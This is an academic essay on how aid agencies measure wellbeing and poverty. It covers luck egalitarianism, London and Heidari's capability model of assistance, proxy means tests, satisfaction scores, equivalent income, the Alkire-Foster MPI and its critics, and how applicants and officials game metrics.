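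In *What's So Shameful about Shameful Revelations?*, Firth (2013) defends luck egalitarianism by analysing shame. She argues that people feel ashamed when they believe they lack something they need to have value. In an ideal egalitarian society, nobody would think a person's value depends on marketable talents, so admitting to a lack of talent would not be shameful. This seems right about the society she describes, but real agencies deal with people who do connect their worth with their work. Wolff later considered gentler methods, such as sensitive interviews combined with counselling, which would help but cost more than a short questionnaire.

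Luck egalitarians can also accept the conflict and trade respect off against fairness. This is often reasonable for basic needs. Most people would accept an embarrassing interview if it got food to someone who was starving. An agency comparing metrics should then count the embarrassment a metric causes against it, as well as its error rate.

In 1999, Anderson objected to luck egalitarians' reasons for giving aid. She imagined a State Equality Board that sends letters with its cheques, telling disabled recipients that their lives are less worth living than other people's and untalented recipients that the market has little use for them. She thought these reasons would be insulting even if the board never posted the letters. She accused luck egalitarians of basing aid on pity, which involves seeing the other person as inferior, rather than on compassion, which responds to suffering. She wanted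 people to claim aid as equals, because they need it to escape oppression and take part in society. Firth replies that the market value of someone's talents is different from the value of the person, so a board could compensate people for low earning power without looking down on them, though it would have to word its letters carefully.

A metric that is more sensitive to people's circumstances usually requires more intimate questions. Nussbaum's capability of bodily integrity includes safety from domestic violence, so someone has to ask a woman whether she is safe at home, possibly with her husband in the next room. Questions about incontinence or loneliness create similar problems.

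Agencies can avoid some of these questions by studying people's surroundings instead. Ratti and Graves, who apply capabilities to the auditing of medical AI, start from the benefit a tool is meant to provide and identify which central capabilities it affects. They then look for the conversion factors that help people get the benefit or prevent them from getting it. In a cash programme, an auditor could check whether buses run to the payment office and whether local custom allows women to travel there alone. These checks protect applicants' privacy and may show that the programme should change its offices, but they cannot establish which of two neighbours needs the money more.

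### Cash or goods

The form of the benefit raises a separate question about paternalism. When an agency hands out food or assigns flats instead of giving people cash, it decides for them what the money is spent on. Critics think this reflects an assumption that poor people can't manage money.

How much a food parcel restricts a family depends on what the family would have bought anyway. If a family given an extra $50 in cash would spend $90 a month on food in total, a parcel with $50 worth of its usual food is as good as cash, because the family can buy the other $40 worth itself and spend the rest of its money as it likes. But if the parcel is worth $120, and the family would have spent only $100 on food had it received $120 in cash, the parcel gives it $20 more food than it would have chosen, unless it can sell some. Housing is less flexible, because a family can't accept half a flat and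 take the rest of its value in cash.

Some arguments for giving goods instead of cash don't depend on doubts about recipients' judgement. Cash is of little use where the shops are empty or landlords turn poor tenants away. A school meal reaches a child even if the adult who controls the household's money would have spent cash on something else. Plain rice may also require less screening than cash, because fewer people who can afford better food will queue for it. Less screening protects applicants' privacy, but this approach works only because the benefit is unattractive, and queuing in public can be humiliating too.

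Anderson's view suggests another argument, based on what citizens owe one another. In her example, a careless driver crashes, injuring her own leg and killing her son. She may suffer far more from losing him than from the injury, but society owes her surgery on the leg and not compensation for her grief. Anderson also holds that people can't sign away their basic freedoms, because others have a duty to respect their dignity whatever they want.

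This explains why a state should guarantee food and medical care rather than a general level of satisfaction, but it is a weaker reason for refusing cash to someone who prefers it. A woman who wants bus fare to work instead of a sack of rice is not selling her freedom, and Anderson herself says that people may choose to live below the level society guarantees them. The case for cash seems stronger where markets work and recipients control their own money.

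Cash payments can still be paternalistic. A government may pay a basic income monthly because it fears that people would waste a lump sum, though it could also have budgetary reasons. It may also attach conditions to the money, or choose recipients by a metric that they would reject.

### London and Heidari's model of assistance

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, use capabilities to define more exactly when an AI system helps people and when it wrongs them. They begin with four things: a person's available resources *x*, her personal characteristics *c*, the conditions of her society *s*, and a way of using the resources, *f*. Together these produce a combination of functionings:

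*b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*)

Her freedom, *Q*, is the set of all combinations she could achieve by choosing different resources and uses. London and Heidari then define two smaller sets of options. The first, her real freedom, written here as *R*, contains every option in *Q* that meets a minimum level of each basic capability, such as those on Nussbaum's list. The second, *M*, contains her best options by her own values. She may have several goals, such as work and family, and an option belongs to *M* if no other option is at least as good for every goal and better for one. London and Heidari do not combine the goals into a single score, so a life devoted to work need not rank above or below one devoted to family.

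An interaction is anything another person or an AI system does that changes her resources, characteristics or social conditions. It is morally permissible only if it satisfies two conditions:

1. If *R* contained at least one option before, it must still contain one afterwards.
2. For every option in *M*, she must still have an option that is at least as good for each of her goals.

These conditions are necessary but not sufficient for an interaction to count as assistance. It must also improve either the person's real freedom or her best options, so a new gadget that only adds a trivial choice does not qualify.

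Suppose Rosa sleeps in a city-centre shelter, sells breakfast from a stall at the bus station and has a sister nearby who looks after her son. The housing agency's software offers her a flat two hours away. The flat would give her the adequate housing she lacks in the shelter, but she would lose the stall and could no longer buy enough food. Each option leaves her below the minimum in some way, so *R* is empty with or without the offer, although a metric that recorded only housing would show the move as a success. A flat near the bus station would meet the minimum and also suit her plans.

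The other kinds of interaction differ in whose goals they serve and in how much control they leave her.

| Interaction | What makes it different | Example in Rosa's case |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance | It improves her real freedom or her ability to pursue her own plans | The agency offers a flat near the stall |
| Justified paternalism | Someone overrides an uninformed choice to serve her own values | A caretaker pulls her away from a flat with a gas leak |
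| Unjustified paternalism | Someone restricts her for her own good without adequate grounds | Officials hide central flats from her because they think the area is bad for her son |
| Coercion | Someone without the right to do so threatens to make her worse off | Officials threaten to take her shelter bed if she refuses the distant flat |
| Exploitation | Someone steers her choice for material gain | A landlord pays the software company to recommend flats that are hard to let |
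| Domination | Someone has enough power to direct her choices whatever her values | An official who controls her tenancy makes her campaign for his party |

London and Heidari treat exploitation and unjustified paternalism as kinds of domination, and both may involve coercion or deception. Exploitation can also occur without coercion or deception, if a person freely accepts an unfair offer.

They set four requirements for justified paternalism. The person intervening must know what the other person would choose after informed reflection, the other person must not know a relevant fact, there must be no way to tell them in time, and the burden of intervening must not outweigh the risk. Their example is a man who pulls his distracted friend off the wrong train. The caretaker could meet these requirements, but an allocation system almost never could, because an agency that takes weeks to process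 an application has time to call the applicant. If Rosa doesn't know that the distant flat has a good school next door, the agency should tell her and let her decide.

The threat to her shelter bed violates the second condition because she would lose her best option and get nothing as good in return. Whether the threat is also coercive depends on whether the agency has a right to reassign the bed. The model does not specify who has such rights, and disputes about conditions on benefits often depend on them.

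The first condition is less useful here because it protects only people who already have an option above the minimum. Many applicants for emergency food or housing have no such option. London and Heidari say in a footnote that an interaction with anyone in that situation should at least not further reduce their access to basic capabilities. The formula for assistance through real freedom also needs a small correction. It requires an improvement on some earlier option in *R*, so it can't be satisfied if *R* was empty, even though London and Heidari clearly regard lifting people above the minimum as the most significant benefit.

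A larger gap for allocation systems is that turning down an applicant changes none of her resources, characteristics or social conditions, so it does not count as an interaction. An agency could therefore leave out half of the poorest households without violating either condition. Dropping a family that already receives aid does count, because it takes resources away.

The model also depends on knowing people's considered values, which London and Heidari distinguish from passing desires. Officials could misuse this distinction to dismiss Rosa's refusal as a passing desire. London and Heidari warn that such misjudgements are likely to be common and that designers should minimise paternalism. They also let the minimum vary with a person's characteristics, so that someone with a profound disability can still reach it. An agency would have to apply this carefully, because a lower minimum makes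 it easier to conclude that a disabled applicant already has enough.

Finally, London and Heidari's model is about benefiting individuals and leaves open whose claims should come first. If Rosa and the old man in the damp room both need the only available flat near the bus station, the agency has to find another way to choose between them.

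## Formal measurement: how each account becomes a number

To choose between Rosa and the old man, the housing agency has to score both on the same scale. Each account of wellbeing provides at least one such scale. The table describes four invented households of equal size competing for one place in a programme.

| Household | Consumption per person per day | Life satisfaction, 0 to 10 | Deprivation score |
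|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3.50 | 6 | 6/18 (1/3) |
| B | $4.10 | 7 | 9/18 (1/2) |
| C | $2.60 | 5 | 4/18 |
| D | $3.10 | 3 | 0 |

A household's deprivation score is the weighted share of ten basic things that it lacks. A, B and C all cook with wood and have no toilet of their own. A also has an earth floor and a child who is out of school. B has no electricity, an undernourished child and nobody who finished six years of school. C has an earth floor and no clean water nearby. D lacks none of the ten, but the father has a painful back injury. The agency gives the place to C if it ranks by consumption, to D if it ranks by satisfaction, and to B if it ranks by deprivations.

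### Consumption, assets and predicted consumption

Consumption per person is a household's total consumption divided by its number of members. Survey staff add up the food a family buys or grows and its other spending, estimate a rent if the family owns its home, and adjust for local prices. Prices act as weights, so a kilo of meat counts for more than a kilo of rice. Martin Ravallion, then director of the World Bank's research department, wrote in *Guest Blog* (2010) that economic theory supports these weights under certain conditions. He accepted that consumption leaves out public services and the way families share what they have. In household B, the calculation assigns the undernourished child $4.10 a day, the same as everyone else.

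If the agency divides a household's money by the number of people in it, it assumes that a child costs as much as an adult and that a large family saves nothing by sharing a stove. A family of six with $15 a day has $2.50 each, so it looks poorer than a widow who lives on $3. Some researchers divide by the square root of household size instead, which gives the family about $6.12 and makes the widow look much poorer. The right adjustment is probably between the two, but the agency has to choose one rule, and the choice matters most to large families and people who live alone.

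Where nobody has measured consumption, an agency can build an asset index from a list of belongings and housing features:

asset index = *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + … + *a*ₘ*u*ₘ

Each *u* is how far the household is above or below the average for one item, in standard deviations, and each *a* is that item's weight. The weights usually come from principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination of items on which households differ most. The index has no units, so it can rank households but can't show whether a household lives on less than $3 a day. The weights also reflect patterns of ownership rather than what people need. Goats may get a negative weight because families who keep them often live far from the electricity grid, so a herder can look poorer for owning them.

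A proxy means test takes its weights from a regression, which finds the formula that comes closest to the actual consumption of the surveyed households:

ln(consumption per person) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*ₘ*x*ₘ + error

Each *x* is an easily observed trait, and ln is the natural logarithm. Using logarithms means that each coefficient *b* stands for a percentage difference, and that a 10% error counts the same for a poor household as for a rich one.

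Suppose the fitted formula starts at 0.80 and adds 0.30 for a house of solid materials, 0.20 for a private toilet and 0.20 for electricity. A and C have only electricity, so they each score 1.00, which converts to $2.72 a day. The formula gives them the same estimate, although A consumes 90 cents more. B scores 1.10, or $3.00. D scores 1.50, or $4.48, which is much too high because the family built its house before the father's injury reduced its income. Catching this would require adding a question about recent illness or lost work.

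Predicted consumption also tends to be closer to the average than actual consumption is. If the formula explains half of the variation in log consumption, and typical consumption is $3, a household that lives on $1.50 will typically get a prediction of about $2.12. This matters most when an agency compares predictions with a fixed poverty line, because many very poor households will appear only slightly poor and some will appear above the line. An agency that pays the lowest-ranked quarter avoids that problem, but it still makes mistakes whenever two households with the same traits live on different amounts. The error rates from African programmes showed that these mistakes are common.

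### Satisfaction scores

A life-satisfaction score takes one question to collect. The difficulty is comparing the answers. If *s* is how satisfied someone really is, the score they report is

*r* = *g*(*s*)

where *g* is that person's way of turning a feeling into a number. Two people who are equally satisfied can report different scores because one reserves 10 for a perfect life and the other gives it to a good one.

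Even when everyone uses the scale in the same way, the steps between the numbers may not be equal. Suppose two people in one village both answer 5, and two people in another answer 2 and 7. The first village has the higher average, 5 against 4.5. But if the step from 6 to 7 is large enough that a 7 should count as 10, the second village's average rises to 6, above the first's. The four individuals stay in the same order, so unequal steps matter little to an agency that ranks individual applicants, as long as the applicants share the same scale.

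Respondents may use the scale differently, so D's score of 3 could reflect the father's injury or a strict way of marking. One way to find out is to ask everyone to rate the life of the same fictional person, a technique called an anchoring vignette. Suppose the respondents in C and D both read about a woman who has enough to eat but can't afford medicine for her son. C's respondent rates her life 6 and their own 5, so they think they are worse off than she is. D's respondent rates her life 2 and their own 3, so they think they are better off. After this correction, C counts as worse off than D and comes first.

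The correction works only if people picture the same woman and judge her by the standard they apply to themselves. It would help with Dworkin's Jill, who thinks ordinary lives amount to little and would presumably give the woman a low rating too. But it can't distinguish someone who rates strictly from someone who has high hopes and really is less satisfied. A welfarist who cares about satisfaction itself would want to correct only the strict rater's answer. The correction also doesn't settle whose answer should represent a household, such as D, where the father might say 3 and his daughter 8.

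### Equivalent income

Economists such as Marc Fleurbaey have developed a measure that uses people's preferences without asking how satisfied they are. It starts from a reference condition, such as good health. A person's equivalent income is the income that, combined with good health, they would consider exactly as good as their present income and present health. If *y* is their actual income and *W* is the most they would give up to be in good health, then

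equivalent income = *y* − *W*

Suppose household D would accept $1.00 less per person per day if the father's back could heal. With consumption as *y*, D's equivalent income is $3.10 − $1.00 = $2.10. If nobody in C has a health problem of this kind, C's equivalent income remains $2.60, and D gets the place. D would still get it if it would give up only 60 cents, but C would get it if D would give up only 40 cents.

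Like a survey of unmet preferences, this measure counts the disability of Sen's cheerful man, unless he has stopped wanting to get around and his *W* is zero. It also gives no extra weight to expensive tastes, because the formula depends only on how people would trade income against health.

The measure is hard to use at very low incomes. A family that spends nearly everything on food can't offer much for a cure, however badly it wants one, so *W* may be small for the people whose health is worst. People also find the question strange. Researchers sometimes estimate the trade-off from a satisfaction survey instead. If chronic pain lowers satisfaction by 0.4 points on average, and an increase of 1 in the logarithm of income raises it by 0.8 points, the equivalent income of someone in pain is *y* × *e*^(−0.4/0.8), or about 61% of *y*. For D that is $1.88. Differences in how strictly people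 rate their satisfaction should roughly cancel out in such averages, unless people in pain also tend to use the scale differently. But this method gives everyone the same trade-off, so the measure no longer respects each person's own priorities, which was its main attraction.

Someone also has to choose the reference condition. Good health is a natural choice, but hours of work and climate have no obvious one. Changing the reference condition can reverse the ranking of two people with different preferences.

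### Counting deprivations

The economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster devised the counting method behind the global MPI. It leaves most decisions to whoever uses it. As set out by Alkire and Foster (2009), in *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement*, and in the textbook chapter *The Alkire-Foster Counting Methodology*, the steps are:

1. Choose the indicators, using data that cover all of them for the same person or household.
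2. Set a deprivation cutoff for each indicator, such as six years of schooling. Record a 1 if the household falls short of it and a 0 if it does not.
3. Give each indicator a weight, so that the weights add up to 1.
4. Add up the weights of everything the household lacks. This is its deprivation score, *c*.
5. Set a poverty cutoff, *k*. A household is poor if *c* ≥ *k*.
6. Calculate the headcount ratio, *H*, which is the share of people who are poor.
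7. Calculate the intensity, *A*, which is the average deprivation score of poor people.
8. Multiply them to get the adjusted headcount ratio, *M*₀ = *H* × *A*.

The global MPI uses a *k* of 1/3 and ten indicators, which the 2026 edition from UNDP weights as follows.

| Dimension | Indicator | A household is deprived if… | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Nutrition | any child, or any adult under 70, is undernourished (among those with nutritional data) | 1/6 |
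| Health | Child mortality | a child under 18 in the family died in the five years before the survey | 1/6 |
| Education | Years of schooling | nobody who is old enough has completed six years of school | 1/6 |
| Education | School attendance | a child is out of school before the age for completing class eight | 1/6 |
| Living standards | Cooking fuel | it cooks with dung, wood, charcoal or coal | 1/18 |
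| Living standards | Sanitation | its toilet falls below the UN standard or it shares the toilet with other households | 1/18 |
| Living standards | Drinking water | it has no safe source, or the walk there and back takes 30 minutes or more | 1/18 |
| Living standards | Electricity | it has none | 1/18 |
| Living standards | Housing | the floor is of earth or another natural material, or the walls or roof are of natural or makeshift materials | 1/18 |
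| Living standards | Assets | it has no car or truck and no more than one item from a list that includes a radio, a telephone, a bicycle and a refrigerator | 1/18 |

With these weights, household A's missing school attendance counts for 3/18 and its wood fire, missing toilet and earth floor for 1/18 each, which makes 6/18. That is exactly the cutoff, so A is poor. B is poor as well, at 9/18. C and D are not. Because the households are the same size:

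*H* = 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5

*A* = (6/18 + 9/18) ÷ 2 = 0.417

*M*₀ = 0.5 × 0.417 = 0.208

Adding the poor households' scores and dividing by four, the total number of households, gives the same figure. It means that poor people experience about 21% of the deprivation that would exist if everyone lacked everything.

Separating *H* and *A* is useful because groups can be poor in different ways. Alkire (2010), in *The co-creator of the UN's new Multidimensional Poverty Index defends her new baby*, compared two ethnic groups in Kenya. About 96% of the Masai were poor, compared with 88% of the Somali, but deprivations were more intense among the Somali (67%) than the Masai (62%). Multiplying these rounded figures gives both groups almost the same *M*₀, about 0.59.

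Before this method, researchers mostly used one of two extreme rules. The union rule counts people as poor if they lack any one thing, and the intersection rule only if they lack everything. With ten indicators, the union rule can include people few would call poor, such as Alkire's example of a self-made millionaire who never went to school. The intersection rule would miss someone who lacks nine things but is healthy. An intermediate *k* avoids both results, but someone has to choose it. Alkire and Foster suggest that it can reflect a judgement about how much deprivation is tolerable, or be set to fit the budget. An agency with one place to give could raise *k* to 1/2, so that only B would qualify.

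### What the formula can and can't show

The method is popular largely because officials can easily break *M*₀ down by region and by indicator. The national figure is the population-weighted average of the regional ones. If A and B live in one village and C and D in another, the villages have an *M*₀ of 0.417 and 0, which average to 0.208. In the example, education accounts for 40% of the total *M*₀, living standards for another 40% and health for 20%. C's earth floor doesn't count towards these shares because the method ignores the deprivations of anyone below the poverty cutoff.

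The calculation uses only yes-or-no answers, so it doesn't matter how anyone numbers the types of toilet from worst to best. Satisfaction averages do depend on the numbering, as the example of the two villages with scores of 5 and 5 and of 2 and 7 showed. However, *M*₀ ignores how far below a cutoff people are. If the best-educated person in B never went to school and now completes five years, *M*₀ stays the same, and then the sixth year removes the whole deprivation. Alkire and Foster offer two related measures that account for depth. *M*₁ replaces each 1 with the shortfall as a fraction of the cutoff, so five years of schooling out of six counts as 1/6 of a deprivation. *M*₂ squares these fractions, which gives more weight to large shortfalls. Both need quantities that can be meaningfully subtracted and divided, and there is no sensible way to calculate how far wood falls short of gas.

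*M*₀ also does not reflect inequality among poor people. If A's score rose to 7/18 and B's fell to 8/18, their burdens would be more equal but *M*₀ would stay the same. Alkire and Foster (2016), in *Dimensional and Distributional Contributions to Multidimensional Poverty*, considered squaring each poor person's deprivation score before averaging, which gives 0.090 for the original scores and 0.087 for the more equal ones. But they proved that essentially no measure can both fall when burdens become more equal in this way and be divided up by indicator. Under the squared measure, for example, the harm of having no electricity depends on what else a household lacks, so no fixed amount can be attributed to electricity. They recommend keeping *M*₀ as the main figure and publishing the squared version next to it.

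### The reward for crossing the cutoff

Suppose an agency can build one private toilet, and it costs the same anywhere. If B gets it, B's score falls from 9/18 to 8/18 and *M*₀ falls from 0.208 to 0.194. If A gets it, A's score falls to 5/18, which is below the cutoff, so A's other deprivations also drop out of the calculation and *M*₀ falls to 0.125. The toilet therefore lowers the index six times as much if it goes to A, the less deprived of the two. Building it for C, which has the lowest consumption, would not change the index.

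The plain headcount is no better, because it falls by half if the toilet goes to A and not at all if it goes to B. *M*₀ falls at least somewhat if B gets the toilet. Squaring the scores narrows the difference further, since the toilet then reduces the index about twice as much in A as in B. The jump disappears if *k* is so low that every deprivation counts. Each toilet then has the same effect wherever it goes, but three of the four households count as poor, and the index no longer identifies those with the most problems at once.

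*Coherent multidimensional poverty measurement* (2017) proposes a family of indices without jumps and calls continuity "a must" for measures based on quantities. Such an index would not jump when a household's walk to the well shortens from 31 minutes to 29. Continuity helps little with electricity if the survey records only whether a household has it, but an index can still avoid counting one connection six times as much as another.

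The size of the jump matters when governments treat the index as a record of progress. UNDP reports that 33 of the 89 countries with trend data have halved their MPI value in under fifteen years. In the example, one toilet cuts the index by 40%. No country with millions of households could get such a fall from so small a change, and nothing in the UNDP figures suggests that these countries tried. But the total alone doesn't show whether the fall came from people just over the cutoff or from those who lacked most, so a reader would also need to know how the deprivation scores of the poorest changed.

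### Ravallion, Alkire and the weights

When the MPI appeared in 2010, Ravallion objected that it was adding up "apples and oranges" without knowing their relative price. Analysts have to choose the MPI's weights because it has no equivalent of the prices used to weight consumption, or of the theory of when those prices are the right weights. He pointed out that, under the weights they chose, the death of a child counts for 1/6, exactly as much as having a dirt floor, cooking with wood and owning almost none of the listed assets combined. He thought many people would reject this comparison if they noticed it, but that an index tends to hide it.

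He also objected on practical grounds that every indicator has to come from the same survey, so the index often can't use the best data on each problem. Another complaint was that its living-standards indicators, such as flooring, probably respond slowly to a recession or a boom, since a family that loses its wages still has the same floor. He preferred to measure consumption as well as possible, measure the other dimensions separately, and let people in each country decide how to trade them off.

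Alkire replied that the weights aren't hidden, since anyone can read them, object to them and recalculate the index with different ones. She followed Sen in treating public argument about weights as an advantage. Illness, death and illiteracy may have no price, and leaving them out gives them a weight of zero, which is also a value judgement. Even existing prices can be doubtful, and she cited concerns about how statisticians value housing. She also argued that separate statistics can't show whether problems coincide. If 30% of people are malnourished and 30% of children are out of school, these could be the same families or different ones, and a policy to help them would differ between the two cases.

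A further reply to Ravallion is that the weights apply to yes-or-no deprivations and don't set an exchange rate between every amount of health and every amount of schooling, as *The Alkire-Foster Counting Methodology* points out. This is true, but his comparison still holds because a child's death and a dirt floor are both yes-or-no deprivations.

How much the weights matter can be checked in the four-household case. Let *L* be the total weight on living standards, and split the rest equally between health and education. The scores are then:

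- A: 1/4 + *L*/4
- B: 1/2
- C: 2*L*/3
- D: 0

B comes first for any *L* below 3/4, so an agency with one place to give could change the weights a great deal without changing its decision. But the list of poor households is much less stable. A drops off when *L* falls below 1/3, and C joins when *L* reaches 1/2.

Alkire and Foster examined 45,884 American adults using income, health, health insurance and schooling. At every cutoff from one to four deprivations, Hispanic respondents had a higher *M*₀ than African-American respondents, who had a higher *M*₀ than white respondents. By contrast, Azpitarte, Gallegos and Yalonetzky studied poverty trends in Australia in the 2000s with three indicators and found that comparisons could be highly sensitive to weights and cutoffs. An agency that uses a count should therefore test whether its decisions change under other reasonable weights, and look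 more closely at the households whose outcomes change.

Ravallion's objection seems stronger against a global league table than against an allocation system. A government can publish ten separate statistics and leave readers to weigh them, but an agency with one place has to choose between B and C. If it has no formula, an official will make the trade-off without writing it down. Ravallion's advice to settle trade-offs in context is still useful, because a food programme has good reason to give nutrition a weight of more than 1/6. Alkire would probably agree, since she encourages countries to build indices with their own weights. Measuring consumption also involves such choices. *Normative Choices in Measurement Design* notes that one-dimensional and multidimensional measures both require decisions about purpose, unit of analysis and poverty line. One such decision is whether to divide consumption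 by household size or by its square root.

Neither side wants to abolish the other's measure. Ravallion agreed that consumption needs to be supplemented with other measures, and *Beyond a single metric* (Alkire, Nogales and Ouagague, 2026) presents a framework that uses both. In the countries where 1.2 billion people are poor by the MPI, the paper finds 971 million living on less than $3 a day. These totals don't show how many people are poor by both measures.

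### Functionings in place of capabilities

Even with agreed weights, the index records functionings rather than capabilities. Alkire and Foster write that a deprivation is "suggestive of capability deprivation" when each indicator stands for something people value. On that basis they interpret *M*₀ as a measure of "unfreedom", by analogy with the economists Pattanaik and Xu, who measured freedom by counting a person's options.

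The analogy assumes that households would meet each cutoff if they could, which is usually true but not for families who go without something by choice. The index can also miss deprivation, as when D scores zero although the father's back limits how well he can move about. Alkire said in 2010 that she wanted to add dimensions including violence, disempowerment and humiliation, and that only a lack of comparable data prevented it. An index without them leaves out much of what Nussbaum means by dignity.

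The index also gives a whole household one score. If a husband finished six years of school, his wife doesn't count as deprived in schooling even if she can't read. Some people can hardly reach the cutoff because of the makeup of their household. Someone over 70 who lives alone has no child who could miss school, and the nutrition indicator leaves out people of that age, so only schooling and living standards can count. If the old man in the damp room is over 70, finished primary school and has solid walls and a gas ring, his missing toilet gives him a score of 1/18. An agency that used the global index to assign flats would turn him down. It would need to add indicators for damp, mobility and isolation before the score could reflect his situation.

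## Formal models: how a measure is gamed once it becomes a target

If the housing agency added damp to its form, the old man's score would rise, and other applicants would have a reason to stop airing their bedrooms. Under Goodhart's law, from 1975, a statistical relationship tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. Damp may be a less reliable sign of bad housing when it decides who gets a flat than in a survey whose answers have no consequences. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues cite a count of at least fifty low- and middle-income countries that use proxy means tests, so the problem could affect many programmes.

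### Who games a metric, and in which direction

Applicants, officials and the allocation system itself can all make a wellbeing measure less accurate. When the measure determines who gets help, applicants want to look worse off, and officials may want their supporters to look worse off too. VoxDev, a website on development economics, reports that local governments often direct programmes to their loyal voters instead of the people who would benefit most.

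When a ministry uses the number to judge an official's performance, the incentive reverses, and the official wants people to look better off. *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?* (Frey and Stutzer, 2008) describes governments that lowered the unemployment rate by no longer counting the long-term unemployed as part of the workforce. It also describes how Greece, Italy and other countries used accounting tricks to meet the deficit limit for joining Europe's monetary union.

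A mayor who certifies households for aid and also reports on local poverty has an incentive to exaggerate supporters' poverty and understate the town's. If the two tasks use separate data, the mayor can do both. If they share data, each deprivation falsely recorded to win a supporter a payment also raises the town's reported poverty. That limits total exaggeration, but the mayor can still record supporters as poor and opponents as comfortable.

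Organisations that serve people in need can inflate a measure of need too. In the US Medicare Advantage programme, the government pays private insurers more for patients with worse diagnoses. *Strategic Feature Selection* (Kaur, Patil and colleagues, 2026) cites a projection that insurers' practice of recording more diagnoses, or more severe ones, would cost an extra $40 billion in 2025, with no clear benefit to patients.

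An allocation system has no supporters to favour, but it pushes up whatever measure its designers chose, possibly at the expense of things they left out.

### Gaming an indicator or improving the condition

Computer scientists study how people respond to a scoring rule under the name strategic classification. In the standard model, a person with traits *x* knows the rule *f* and picks the change *a* that maximises

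*f*(*x* + *a*) − *c*(*a*; *x*)

where *c* is the cost of making the change. A family puts off mending its roof if the extra chance of a payment is worth more to it than a dry house.

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) distinguishes gaming from improvement. Gaming changes the prediction but not the outcome being predicted, while improvement changes both. In the paper's example, an employer scores programmers by their contributions to open-source software. This encourages improvement if contributing makes people better programmers, but if good programmers merely tend to contribute more, extra contributions raise the score without improving skill. The employer has to know which is true, and Miller and colleagues prove that designing rules that reward improvement is as hard as inferring causal relationships.

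A rule that rewards a symptom can still do good if the easiest way to change the symptom is to change its cause. For example, children gain weight as a result of being well fed, so a clinic that rewards weight gain will probably get better-fed children as long as feeding a child is easier than tampering with the scales.

Gaming a school attendance measure can be harmless or harmful. Conditional cash transfers pay families when their children attend, and *Social Protection in the Developing World* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2022) reports that the number of developing countries running them more than doubled in about a decade. A family that sends its daughter to school only for the money is gaming the measure harmlessly, provided that she really attends and somebody teaches her. A teacher who marks absent children as present, however, is gaming it in the ordinary sense.

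Suppose instead that an agency pays households that are poor by the global MPI. Household A is exactly at the cutoff, so it would lose its payment if its child went back to school. A therefore has a reason to keep the child out of school, because of the same jump at the cutoff that gives the agency an outsized reward for moving A across it.

The definitions that Miller and colleagues use don't separate this from ordinary cheating. Under them, a rule encourages gaming whenever it fails to improve the outcome on average, which covers both a family that hides a motorcycle and one that keeps a child home from school. For an agency, keeping the child home is much worse, because the child actually loses schooling. Indicators of functionings, meaning what people do and are, have no general advantage here. People who chase such an indicator may benefit if the reward is for reaching the functioning,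 but they may harm themselves if it is for lacking it.

Shopping provides some evidence that people will stay in a state that earns a reward. *Treatment Allocation with Strategic Agents* (2020) describes a promotion by the Chinese retailer Alibaba that gave discounts to customers who had left a product in their online basket for 24 hours. Customers increasingly left things there that they might otherwise have bought at once. But waiting a day for a discount is only a slight inconvenience, so the example is weak evidence of how many parents would give up a year of their child's schooling for a transfer.

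An agency could avoid the problem by making attendance a condition of payment and selecting households by traits they can't easily change. Banerjee and colleagues give age as an example of a trait that governments can use without distorting what people buy or how much they work.

*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues more generally that accurate proxies are rarely easy to game, because their accuracy usually reflects a causal connection. For a charity hiring committed staff, five years of volunteering for ten hours a week is a good proxy and hard to fake, while a single ten-hour stint is neither. By the same reasoning, an agency might give more weight to five years without electricity than to a house without power on the day of the visit. However, requiring a long record would miss people who have just become poor, such as household D after the father's injury.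 A family that went without electricity for years to qualify would also have suffered serious hardship.

### Cheap lies and costly ones

Agencies often respond to gaming by dropping the indicators that are easiest to manipulate. US officials removed protein-calorie malnutrition and angina from the Medicare payment formula in 2024 partly for this reason. Kaur and colleagues show that dropping indicators for this reason alone is generally a mistake. An easily manipulated indicator is worth keeping if it predicts need well and the remaining ones are about as easy to manipulate. Dropping it makes sense when a similar indicator is harder to manipulate.

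Their model helps explain why. If an indicator has weight *w* and changing it by *a* costs *ha*²/2, whoever fills in the form changes the indicator by *w*/*h*, which raises the score by *w*²/*h*. Suppose the agency splits the weight equally between two interchangeable indicators with the same cost. Each now changes by half as much and counts for half as much, so the total rise is only *w*²/(2*h*). Dropping one would put all the weight back on the other and double the rise. The model assumes that manipulation leaves the real outcome unchanged, so it doesn't cover a family that keeps a child out of school to raise its score.

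Another approach is to choose the weights taking into account how hard each indicator is to manipulate, which *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) tested in Kenya. However, *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) summarises earlier findings that robust rules can force even qualified people to spend effort on qualifying, and that unequal ability to game leads to unfair outcomes.

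People can also simply lie. Banerjee and colleagues model a programme that pays *t* for every dollar by which a person's estimated income falls short of a line. The estimate gives weight *α* to what the person reports, and the rest to an independent check. If someone's true income is *y*, and a larger *k* means that lying costs them more, they report

*y* − *αt*/*k*

When *k* is the same for everyone, they all understate their income by the same amount, so the government can correct for it. In the model, it does best by relying entirely on self-reports. Banerjee and colleagues warn that this may not be realistic. If *k* varies, self-reports can rank people in the wrong order. For example, if *α* is 1 and *t* is 0.5, a scrupulous man who lives on $2.50 a day and has a *k* of 1 reports $2.00. A practised liar who lives on $3.50 and has a *k* of 0.25 reports $1.50, so he ranks ahead of the poorer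 man for aid.

### Happiness scores that carry consequences

Satisfaction scores are especially vulnerable to this because nobody can check them. A bad conscience may be the only thing that deters applicants from answering falsely. As *k* in the formula approaches zero, applicants understate their satisfaction more, until everyone answers 0, the bottom of the scale. If only some applicants understate their satisfaction, the honest ones lose their places.

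Adjusting applicants' ratings of their own lives by how they rate a fictional woman's life would not help much, because they could rate her life a 9 and their own a 1, which would make them look even worse off. Equivalent income has a similar weakness, since someone in pain can exaggerate how much income they would give up to be well.

Frey and Stutzer argued that once a government promises to maximise national happiness, citizens have an incentive to misreport their happiness to influence policy, and the government has an incentive to manipulate the index. The government could also pick whichever measure looks best, such as life satisfaction or the share of the day people spend in an unpleasant mood. Frey and Gallus (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Policy*, conclude that once a national index becomes a policy goal, it can no longer be trusted to reflect people's true happiness.

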